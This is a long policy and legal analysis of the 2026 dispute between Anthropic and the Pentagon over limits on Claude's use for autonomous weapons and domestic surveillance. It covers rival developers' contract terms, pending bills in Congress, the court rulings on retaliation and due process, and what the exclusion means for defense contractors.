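Anthropic probably knows more than anyone else about Claude's general weaknesses, but the Pentagon knows far more about combat, including how often tired or frightened people make the same mistakes as Claude. Anthropic's knowledge also seems to justify a warning rather than a ban, since a buyer who understands a risk can normally choose to take it. Anthropic's best reply is that the people a weapon kills by mistake did not choose to take that risk.

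This premise also supports the two restrictions very unequally. The reliability objection to autonomous weapons gets weaker as models improve, and Amodei described it as a limit of "today's technology". The objection to surveillance gets stronger, because a more reliable model compiles better profiles of more people. If Claude became as accurate as a trained soldier, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep the weapons ban. It gave one when it told the court that giving up its essential limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But that is a moral position, and Anthropic's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on moral questions.

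**The law is behind the technology.** The example of the two million phones supports this, but the obvious objection is that Congress should fill the gap. When the Senate does not pass a bill on purchased data, a company whose contracts prohibit the practice is deciding a question that elected representatives left open. Anthropic can answer that it has not made law for anyone, because its terms bind only customers who choose Claude, and the Pentagon can still buy the data and analyze it with another model. That answer is weaker if the other developers adopt the same terms.

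**A company may decline to sell.** Castro gives the example of robot makers that have pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots. Anthropic, however, wanted to keep selling on conditions after its model had become part of classified systems. A customer that already depends on a product is less free to leave than a new one. Governments can also legally compel some suppliers in an emergency. Still, software companies routinely sell on conditions, and Anthropic's offers to help the Pentagon change suppliers answered much of the complaint about dependence.

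The government argues that no company should have the final say over what the military does, and Anthropic argues that a company does not have to supply everything the military wants. These arguments conflict less than the public statements did, because both can be true as long as the military can buy from someone else.

### The terms that rival developers accepted

OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon the day after announcing the agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", so OpenAI has set limits of its own only if the clauses that follow require something that the law does not.

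The terms on weapons in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon seem to add little to existing rules. The Pentagon agrees that OpenAI's system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, which a commander can exercise when deploying the weapon. A weapon that satisfies the directive might therefore satisfy the contract too. The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, which already binds the department.

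OpenAI got stronger limits on surveillance, though only after it amended the agreement on 2 March. The new text rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data from commercial sources. That would probably prohibit the project with two million phones, which means the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI close to one it had refused from Anthropic days earlier. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while looking for something else. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the system.

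OpenAI claims that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they are today, so that later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that this appears to be wrong. The contract gives OpenAI some support by citing the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but only in the sentence on testing. The sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy", which more naturally means the policy in force at the time. The disagreement will matter in practice if Michael's revision relaxes the directive.

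OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. The Pentagon can use its models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs and can update the safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited requests). Cleared OpenAI engineers also help the government use the system. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which the contract does not provide. This is a real obstacle for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a reliable connection could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

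These safeguards give OpenAI more practical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the government mainly feared that a supplier could interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's. The published clauses do not specify what happens if a classifier blocks a lawful request, though the "all lawful purposes" wording favors the Pentagon on that point. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a commentary on the dispute, reports that observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's or even ineffective. That suspicion was fair for the weapons clause but is too harsh for the amended surveillance clause.

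Much less is public about Google and xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX. *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* (Annett and Giordano) describes a plan to put Grok on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google and SpaceX were among the eight companies in the May agreements, which cover classified networks "for lawful operational use". If their contracts contain nothing more specific, the government has promised them only that it will obey the law, which it was already required to do. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI developer the same terms as OpenAI, so Google and xAI may have received similar protections without publishing them.

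| Term | Anthropic's position, February 2026 | OpenAI's published terms | Google and xAI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Two restrictions on otherwise lawful use | All lawful purposes, with some limits | "Lawful operational use" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | No specific limit reported |
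| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No specific limit reported |
| Technical control | None after delivery | Cloud only; OpenAI runs the safety software | Not reported |
| Remedy for a breach | Object, sue or withhold new models | OpenAI can terminate the contract | Not reported |

### Congress as a third decision-maker

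Because the "all lawful uses" clause depends on the law, Congress could change what the clause permits in every contract at once. It could do so without persuading any supplier, and it could set limits that would still apply if the Pentagon changed its policy. Members introduced several bills to set such limits in 2026, but Congress had not enacted any by mid-November.

The closest match to Anthropic's restrictions is the AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced in March. According to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026), it would prohibit fully autonomous weapons that kill without human authorization, and the use of AI in domestic mass surveillance and nuclear launch decisions. Democrats wrote most of the competing proposals. Defining autonomous weapons is a difficulty for all of them. S. 4697, a bill before the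 U.S. Congress, covers any weapon system that, once activated, can "identify, select, or engage targets" without further human involvement. Read literally, this definition would include a system that only identifies targets and leaves the shooting to a person, because it uses the word "or".

The proposal with the best prospects is in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, for fiscal year 2027. The then Republican-controlled Senate Armed Services Committee largely adopted a text by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's bill aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" also appears in S. 4682,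 another bill before the U.S. Congress.

According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text would turn the directive's review process into law and explain what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how the weapon selected targets, along with any failures and near misses. The text would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Pentagon testers would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds.

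That text would settle only part of the dispute with Anthropic. It would make lethal autonomous weapons safer, which addresses Amodei's concern about reliability. But it accepts such weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the department could still want Claude for purposes that Anthropic prohibits. The committee's language on domestic surveillance is less specific than that of other Democratic proposals, so the gap in the law on purchased data might remain.

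Congress has done less about contract terms. In March Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to stop federal agencies from retaliating against technology companies that try to limit how customers use their products. It failed along party lines. In October Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require any company with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to disclose who can access its model weights and any worrying behavior by its models. The company would also have to report national security incidents, such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours. Vincent describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's buying power to enforce safety standards, but it would not restrict what the Pentagon does with the models. It would give the department, for every large supplier, some of the information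 it said it lacked about Anthropic.

Only one of these proposals deals directly with the designation powers. In June the House Armed Services Committee (2026) listed an amendment by Representative George Whitesides to its version of the NDAA. When the Pentagon acts on a supply chain risk affecting a domestic supplier with a facility security clearance, the amendment would require it to notify the supplier and let the supplier respond. Anthropic had such a clearance. The change would matter most for Section 3252, which gives a supplier no right to reply. According to the committee's summary, the amendment would also expand reports to Congress, but the summary mentions no change to what counts as a supply chain risk.

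| Measure | Subject | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061 | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives Directive 3000.09 | Law |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance, nuclear launch | Introduced in March |
| Liccardo amendment | Retaliation against companies that limit use | Failed in March |
| Gillibrand nuclear bill | AI in targeting nuclear weapons | Introduced on 2 June |
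| Senate NDAA, S. 4784 | Human judgment, testing, nuclear launch | Committee approved it 18–9; a vote to begin debate failed in July |
| House NDAA, H.R. 8800 | Defense policy generally | House passed it 216–212 on 22 July |
| Whitesides amendment | Notice and reply for cleared domestic suppliers | In a package of amendments at the committee stage in June; inclusion in a final law uncertain |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Security reports by large AI contractors | Proposed by October |

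Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a single NDAA since September, although the full Senate never passed its version. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicted no floor vote before December. It called a final law likely but said that the overall level of spending and the war with Iran were holding up agreement. It did not list the AI rules among the major disputes, though this may only be because the negotiators have bigger disagreements to settle.

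If Congress does not finish the bills by 3 January 2027, they expire, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed, whose text the Senate committee used, is in line to chair that committee. The autonomous weapons rules would probably return in some form, perhaps with stronger limits on surveillance. The president could still veto them. Until some version becomes law, the Pentagon and its suppliers will continue to set most of these limits.

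## Free speech and fair procedure as limits on exclusion

Both sides accept that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She blocked the two posts of 27 February and the Section 3252 designation until she could decide the case. But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, then paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

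The courts therefore had to decide why the government excluded Anthropic and whether it followed a fair procedure. An agency can drop a supplier for many reasons, including poor ones, but the First Amendment forbids it from doing so to punish protected speech. The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause usually requires notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a legal right. Anthropic won its First Amendment and due process arguments in California but lost both in Washington.

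### The test for retaliation

A company that claims retaliation has to prove three things:

1. It said or did something that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government responded in a way that would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. The protected speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The burden then moves to the government, which can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California added that proving it *could* have done so is not enough. Suppose a contractor criticizes an agency in the press and also overcharges it. The agency can end the contract if it would have done so for the overcharging alone, even if the criticism also angered its officials.

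Courts apply a looser test when the government acts as an employer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the source of the test, a school board had dismissed a teacher for criticizing it in a letter to a newspaper. Judges weigh the employee's interest in speaking on a matter of public concern against the employer's interest in running its services efficiently. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this test to independent contractors, in the case of a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials. An agency can therefore sometimes end a contract over disruptive speech for which it could not punish an ordinary citizen.

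### Judge Lin on speech and motive

The government argued that the case did not involve speech because Anthropic had simply turned down a contract term. Lin disagreed, holding that Anthropic was speaking when it explained its two restrictions, whether in public or privately to the Pentagon. Lin cited two Supreme Court decisions. In *Janus* (2018), the justices recognized that bargaining over public employees' benefits can raise matters of great public concern. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), they held that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment by attacking a group's business relationships instead of its words.

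Her definition of protected speech is broad because it includes private explanations. Most suppliers that turn down a term give a reason, so most failed negotiations would involve protected speech. Many of these suppliers would still fail the rest of the test, because an agency that only stops buying can usually show that the supplier's refusal was reason enough to stop.

The government did not contest the second element, that its actions would discourage speech. Lin drew on a brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026), whose members feared that the government could treat them the same way without "findings or process". Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned her that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who understand the technology best.

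Anthropic had support from groups that often disagree with each other. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief in California with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. In Washington, the Center for Democracy and Technology joined the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) in support of interim relief. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' foundation, argued there that the government was imposing unconstitutional conditions that reached beyond the contract. It cited a 2013 Supreme Court decision, which held that the government may not use its funding to control what a recipient says outside the program it funds. That argument fits Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic better than it fits the Section 4713 designation, which covers only Pentagon purchases.

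Lin inferred the officials' motive mainly from what they had written. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the company had "opted to publicly spat with DoW", and that the risk rose as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that officials had little reason to announce the punishment on social media before anyone had made the required findings, unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

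The phrase "strong-arm", which appears in both posts, is weaker evidence of retaliation than the memo. Lin took it to mean public pressure, but Trump accused Anthropic of trying to force the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, which is a complaint about the contract. Michael's reasons in the memo were also mixed. He listed the contract terms and the alleged approval role before he mentioned the press.

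Lin also found the government's other conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act shortly before the designation, Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after, and the White House later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. The Defense Production Act threat is the weakest of the three examples, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

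Lin refused to apply the *Pickering* balance because the government had gone well beyond managing its own contracts. It had barred Anthropic from every agency and tried to stop private companies from dealing with it. Making a public example of a company also deters others, which Lin considered regulation. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that actions other than keeping or ending a contract fall outside *Pickering*, and that Lin should consider the three actions together. An agency that quietly issued a designation, without the posts, would have a better claim to the looser *Pickering* test.

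Lin added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* too, because the measures went much further than a hypothetical risk of sabotage could justify. She distinguished a 2026 case in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by a federal employees' union against an executive order. The hostile remarks in that case were in a sheet of talking points accompanying the order, whereas Trump and Hegseth had put theirs directly in the orders against Anthropic.

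### Would a silent refusal have had the same result?

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit majority agreed with Lin on the first two elements, that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a materially adverse action. But it found "no causal connection" between them and attributed the designation to the failure of the contract negotiations. In April, the panel had similarly called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the determination, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

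Lin reviewed three government actions, two of which were the insulting posts. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Section 4713 designation, so it could consider the posts only as evidence of motive. Lin also considered sworn statements and Michael's email of 4 March, which were not in the Pentagon's official record. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so the difference in the records can explain only part of the disagreement.

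The remaining question is whether Hegseth would have designated a company that refused the same terms but said nothing in public. The government told Lin that he would have. It pointed out that Amodei had advocated AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. For each of the main facts, the table gives Lin's inference and an alternative that supports the government. The alternatives are possible readings, not quotations from the majority.

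| Fact | Judge Lin's inference | Inference that favors the government |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon accepted the two restrictions for about two years | The restrictions alone did not make it distrust Anthropic | Until autumn 2025 it had not asked Anthropic to drop them |
| Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February | He did so only after the dispute had reached the press | He made it depend on signing, not on silence |
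| The government says it fears hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allows | Anthropic could not have escaped by accepting the terms | Anthropic's refusal made such changes seem more likely |
| Michael was still negotiating on 4 March | The Pentagon wanted to punish the publicity and would then have made a deal | Officials cared about the terms more than the criticism |

Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for the majority, because he told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" and did not tell it to stop talking. The ultimatum also weakens Lin's claim that signing would not have saved the company. OpenAI's case supports the majority too, since OpenAI publicly announced limits much like Anthropic's and kept its contract. However, OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's clause and had not criticized the department, so the comparison doesn't show how the Pentagon would have treated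 a company that refused the clause quietly.

The timing is harder for the majority to explain. Trump posted his order before the deadline had passed, and on the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael thought a deal was close. The government can reply that Amodei had publicly refused on 26 February, and that Hegseth had promised to act if Anthropic missed the deadline. But Lin considered that same public refusal protected speech, so it is hard to separate the two motives by date.

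The majority could have ruled for the Pentagon on narrower grounds, by finding that speech was one motive but that Hegseth would have acted anyway. Its claim of "no causal connection" is stronger, and hard to reconcile with a memo that cites the company's behavior in the press as a reason for the increased risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also notes that the majority considered Anthropic's stated concerns about the government's "AI-first" strategy significant. A court can properly use speech, such as a threat, as evidence of what someone intends to do. But if Anthropic's opinions helped to show that it was a risk, they had some connection to the designation.

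Lin's ruling has a corresponding weakness. Lawfare reports that both sides considered the case ready for a final decision on the written record, so she decided it without a trial. To do that, she had to give the government the benefit of every reasonable inference and conclude that no reasonable factfinder could side with it. Two appeals judges then sided with it on a closely related designation. The evidence that speech was a substantial motive is strong, but it seems reasonable people can disagree about whether the Pentagon would have acted anyway.

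Henderson's dissent does not help settle whether Hegseth retaliated. Her reading of the definition was enough reason to strike down the designation, so she did not need to decide that question.

### Notice and the chance to respond

A company has no constitutional right to a government contract, so Anthropic relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which required it to show that the government had both damaged its reputation and taken away some legal right. The classic case, from 1971, concerned a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and forbid anyone to sell them liquor. On 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied the doctrine to Hesai Technology, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The label hurt Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for some contracts.

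Lin found that Anthropic had suffered the same combination of harms. The government argued that the company's growing revenue disproved any stigma, but the growth it cited came after Lin blocked the designation in March.

Lin then had to decide how much procedure the Constitution required. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in acting without them. She thought the risk of a mistake was serious because the Michael memo was wrong about how Anthropic delivers Claude, and the company could easily have explained the error. Hegseth had warned Anthropic on 24 February that he might designate it, but he had mentioned no security flaw that it could have responded to.

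In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic (2026) says it received the Section 4713 notice on 4 March. Hegseth had signed the determination on 3 March, but Anthropic did not receive it until 19 March, ten days after suing the Pentagon.

In a real emergency, the government may act first and hear the company later. For example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money abroad if the government announced a freeze in advance. Lin saw no comparable emergency. The Pentagon was worried about what Anthropic might put in future models, but it decides when to install them. She accepted that officials will often be able to use Section 3252 without notice, such as against a foreign supplier with no due process rights, but Anthropic was an American company with substantial federal business.

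The D.C. Circuit majority found an emergency and, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, excused the lack of advance process because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. Section 4713's urgent procedure also permits late notice. One objection is that the Pentagon had time for the normal process, since it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and a company normally has only 30 days to reply to a proposed exclusion. The continued use did not persuade the majority, which described the government's work with Anthropic as limited. The law firm thinks that description is inconsistent with the facts.

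The two timetables have a better justification. Excluding Anthropic from new purchases immediately could keep the Pentagon from becoming more dependent on Claude during a war, while removing Claude slowly could avoid disrupting operations. But this reasoning would justify skipping notice for almost any supplier the military distrusted in wartime, so the statute's requirement of urgency would do little to protect suppliers until the war ended.

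The majority's conclusion is also in some tension with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier. As Lin described it, *Hesai* requires the government to tell a company about the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing before labeling it a security risk, unless the government shows a particular need for haste. A defender of the majority could say that the Iran war created that need.

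### Less intrusive measures and harmless error

Hegseth made the required finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin saw no sign in the record that anyone had considered an alternative. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to discuss the alternatives when he notified Congress, but the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees did not. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The government argued in the California case that ordinary powers would not have dealt with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not mentioned that problem.

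Lin also found that the department erred under Section 3252 by using Michael's memo in place of the assessment by the under secretary for intelligence that its own regulation requires. Michael said his office had taken over AI risk assessments after reorganizations in 2025, but the department had not changed the regulation. The substitution mattered because Michael was negotiating the contract while he assessed the company's trustworthiness. This error would not by itself invalidate the Washington designation, since Section 4713 has no such requirement.

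The speed of the process also led Lin to conclude that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael produced his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and Hegseth signed the next day. The Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that an official may begin with a preference, but the agency in that case spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Here, the officials making the recommendation already knew what their superior wanted.

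The government argued that any procedural errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the outcome. Lin thought Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had been better informed. The argument could also hurt the government's case, because the more firmly Hegseth was committed, the more plausible it became that the later findings were a formality.

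After Anthropic responded, the Pentagon reaffirmed the Section 4713 designation on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). Anthropic filed a second petition in case it needed to challenge that decision separately. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket shows that the appeals court combined the two cases on 24 June and ordered more briefs. The majority then held that the lack of advance notice had not prejudiced Anthropic, because the company had been able to respond and its answers had not changed Hegseth's findings.

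The June decision is relevant but does not show what Hegseth would have done in February. By June he had publicly called his decision final, the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic, and its lawyers were defending the designation in two courts. An official in that position has strong reasons not to admit a mistake. Advance notice is valuable mainly because it lets a company respond before officials have committed themselves.

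### The claims that failed in California

Anthropic also argued that Trump's order to every agency violated the separation of powers, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to issue it. Lin rejected this claim, but only because Anthropic had not proved that Trump lacked the power. Under Supreme Court precedent, a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Her order still stops agencies from carrying out the Presidential Directive because of the First Amendment and due process violations. A later president who gave neutral reasons and followed a fair procedure might be able to issue a similar order.

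Anthropic's claim under a law that forbids agencies to impose unauthorized sanctions succeeded against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It failed against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because Anthropic had not shown that their actions were final. Anthropic conceded that several more defendants, such as the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, had not taken part.

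### The prospects of rehearing

Courts of appeals rarely grant rehearing en banc, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks Anthropic's chances may be better than usual because the issues are new and important, one judge dissented, and a California court reached a different result. Morse expects the full court to take the case.

Some of the issues suit rehearing better than others. The retaliation claim depends heavily on particular officials' motives, and a full court has less reason to reconsider a conclusion that mainly affects the parties. The meaning of "manipulate" affects every supplier, so it is a stronger candidate. The due process claim may be too, because full courts rehear cases partly to keep their decisions consistent, and Anthropic can argue that the panel departed from *Hesai*.

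Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, the exclusion may continue for some time. The panel refused to suspend the designation in April, and agreeing to rehear the case would not by itself reverse that decision. A victory on procedure alone might also change little. In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found a due process violation but sent the matter back to the Pentagon without canceling the label. To be confident of removing the designation, Anthropic needs to win its argument about the definition or its retaliation claim.

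The paused Ninth Circuit appeal could produce a second appellate ruling on the same officials' motives. If that court agreed with Lin, the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in, although it could still treat the two designations as separate cases.

### How far judges should defer

The government's case for deference starts with the harm that mistakes can cause. Judges have no intelligence staff and are not responsible when a military operation fails. A wrongly excluded company loses money, but soldiers could die if a court wrongly kept an unreliable system in use. The D.C. Circuit made a similar comparison in April, when it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to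 Bloomberg Government.

Making retaliation too easy to prove is also dangerous, because a supplier that expected to lose its contract could attack the Pentagon in the press and then claim that any exclusion was punishment. The government can defeat such a claim by proving that it would have acted anyway. But this works only if judges believe officials about how they would have assessed the risk, and courts usually defer to officials on security judgments of this kind.

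Anthropic can accept that courts should defer to officials on how dangerous a supplier is and still object to deference on why officials acted. Judges don't need military expertise to see that officials complained about the press, that the wrong under secretary wrote the risk assessment, or that letters to Congress left out a required explanation. Lin cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court wrote that national security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". The government can also cite that decision, because the Supreme Court gave weight to the government's security judgment and ruled in its favor.

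Lin also noted that the government had obeyed her injunction for five months without identifying any harm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so the Pentagon always had some exclusion in place.

Anthropic's best argument is that if judges deferred completely to the government, officials could punish a supplier for its criticism by citing the criticism as proof that they could not trust it. In Lin's court, the government defended the designation largely by saying that it no longer trusted Anthropic, and it gave the company's public criticism as one of the reasons. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

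## How far an exclusion reaches

Judge Lin struck down one designation and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other, so whether a company may use Claude now depends on whom it is working for. As written, the orders against Anthropic together covered the Pentagon's own purchases, contractors' work for the Pentagon, every other federal agency, and contractors' business with anyone else. The exclusion still applies to the Pentagon's purchases and to contractors' work on them.

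| Area | Orders that claimed to cover it | What the statutes allow | What the courts did | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own purchases | Both designations and both posts | Section 3252 covers national security systems; Section 4713 covers information technology generally | Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation; the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under Section 4713 | Exclusion in force |
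| Contractors' work for the Pentagon | Both designations, the Hegseth Directive and the removal memorandum of 5 March | The same limits apply | The same rulings apply | Exclusion in force for covered technology |
| Other federal agencies | Presidential Directive | Each agency head can use Section 4713 for that agency's purchases | Lin barred agencies from carrying out the directive | No government-wide ban, but an agency may choose not to buy |
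| Contractors' unrelated business | Hegseth Directive | Nothing, as the government conceded | Lin struck down the ban | No ban |

### The Pentagon and its contractors

The Pentagon can already choose its own suppliers, so the designation matters mainly because it lets the department order contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor.

The Pentagon's chief information officer used that power broadly. In a memorandum of 5 March, he applied the ban to all contracts with defense suppliers and told officials to write it "into all current and future contracts". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this memorandum as part of the Section 3252 designation, which Lin blocked in March and struck down in August. Since then the Pentagon has had to base the ban on Section 4713 or its ordinary contracting powers. A company that only sews uniforms for the Army could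 therefore find the ban in its contract and have a fair argument that Section 4713 does not support it, because that section is limited to information technology.

The August ruling changed little for most technology contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the exclusion as an active requirement until a court or the Pentagon changes it.

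### Other federal agencies

Neither supply chain statute authorizes the president to order a government-wide ban like the one in Trump's post. Lin noted that Section 3252 does not let the defense secretary exclude a company from other agencies' work. Another agency head could exclude Anthropic under Section 4713, but would have to make separate findings. The agencies that cut off Claude in the spring mostly just cited Trump's order.

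Lin's injunction forbids them to carry out that order, but they may still drop Claude because it costs too much or works badly. This makes compliance hard to check, because an agency that never restored Claude may have been quietly following the president's wishes or may have found another product. The injunction also makes a small exception for what the Federal Housing Finance Agency does as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage companies it controls, because Anthropic did not answer the government's objection on that point.

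The administration has not been united on the exclusion. In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed it despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

### Why the secondary boycott was unlawful

Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to write brochures for its airline customers. The government conceded before Lin that no statute authorized this. It argued that she should not review the ban, because a court can normally set aside only a "final agency action". The government said she should assume that Hegseth hadn't meant what he wrote, since he so clearly lacked the authority.

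An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. Hegseth had called his decision final and effective immediately, and he never withdrew it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the order had legal consequences because any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the Pentagon after the post was violating it. The Pentagon could punish such a company quietly by not giving it another contract. Lin compared the post to an Environmental Protection Agency press release announcing that the agency would stop considering certain pesticide studies. The D.C. Circuit had treated that release as a binding rule in 2003. Lin added that if an official's lack of authority put an order beyond review, courts could not stop agencies from exceeding their powers.

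The government's position is less persuasive because the Pentagon did not clearly disown the ban. The formal designation letters were narrower than the post, and Amodei told customers on 5 March that most of them would be unaffected. But at the March hearing, the government's lawyer refused to accept an injunction against the ban and said the department would "take action as needed". Contractors had good reason to take the post seriously, and several law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

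Lin's ruling on the boycott is probably the most secure part of her judgment, because it depends mainly on the government's concession, whereas her retaliation ruling depends on disputed inferences about motive.

It is not clear whether the government appealed the August judgment. The appeal that AP (2026) reported in April concerned only the preliminary injunction. The government normally has 60 days to appeal a final judgment, which gave it until late October. After the D.C. Circuit's decision in September, the National Law Review reported no further action in the California case. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the ruling a clear win for Anthropic. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the government did not appeal. An appeal against a preliminary injunction usually becomes moot once a final judgment replaces the injunction, so without a new appeal the Ninth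 Circuit may never rule on the dispute.

### One firm with three uses of Claude

Suppose an engineering firm uses Claude in three ways. It sells targeting software to the Army that uses Claude to sort sensor reports and suggest targets to an officer. Its programmers use a Claude coding assistant to write maintenance software under a Navy contract. Its payroll office uses Claude to answer employees' questions and check timesheets.

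If the Pentagon has written the Section 4713 exclusion into its contracts, those terms bind the firm. A cautious firm would also follow the standard clause on supply chain orders, FAR 52.204-30, which may apply even though its definition of an order does not clearly include a Section 4713 determination.

The exclusion clearly covers the targeting software, because the Army is buying information technology with Claude inside it. The firm has to replace Claude with another model. If the standard clause applies, the firm must also report Claude's presence within three business days of finding it, and explain within ten more business days what it has done about the problem. When the firm bids for new work, it has to make the representation in FAR 52.204-29 or disclose Claude and seek a waiver, though the same doubt about the definition of an order applies.

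If a firm's programmers use Claude as a coding assistant on a Navy project, the Navy never receives Claude, but the standard clause also covers use in performing the contract. The programmers should stop using Claude on that project, and the firm should report the earlier use if the clause applies. They can still use it on work for commercial customers if they keep the projects separate.

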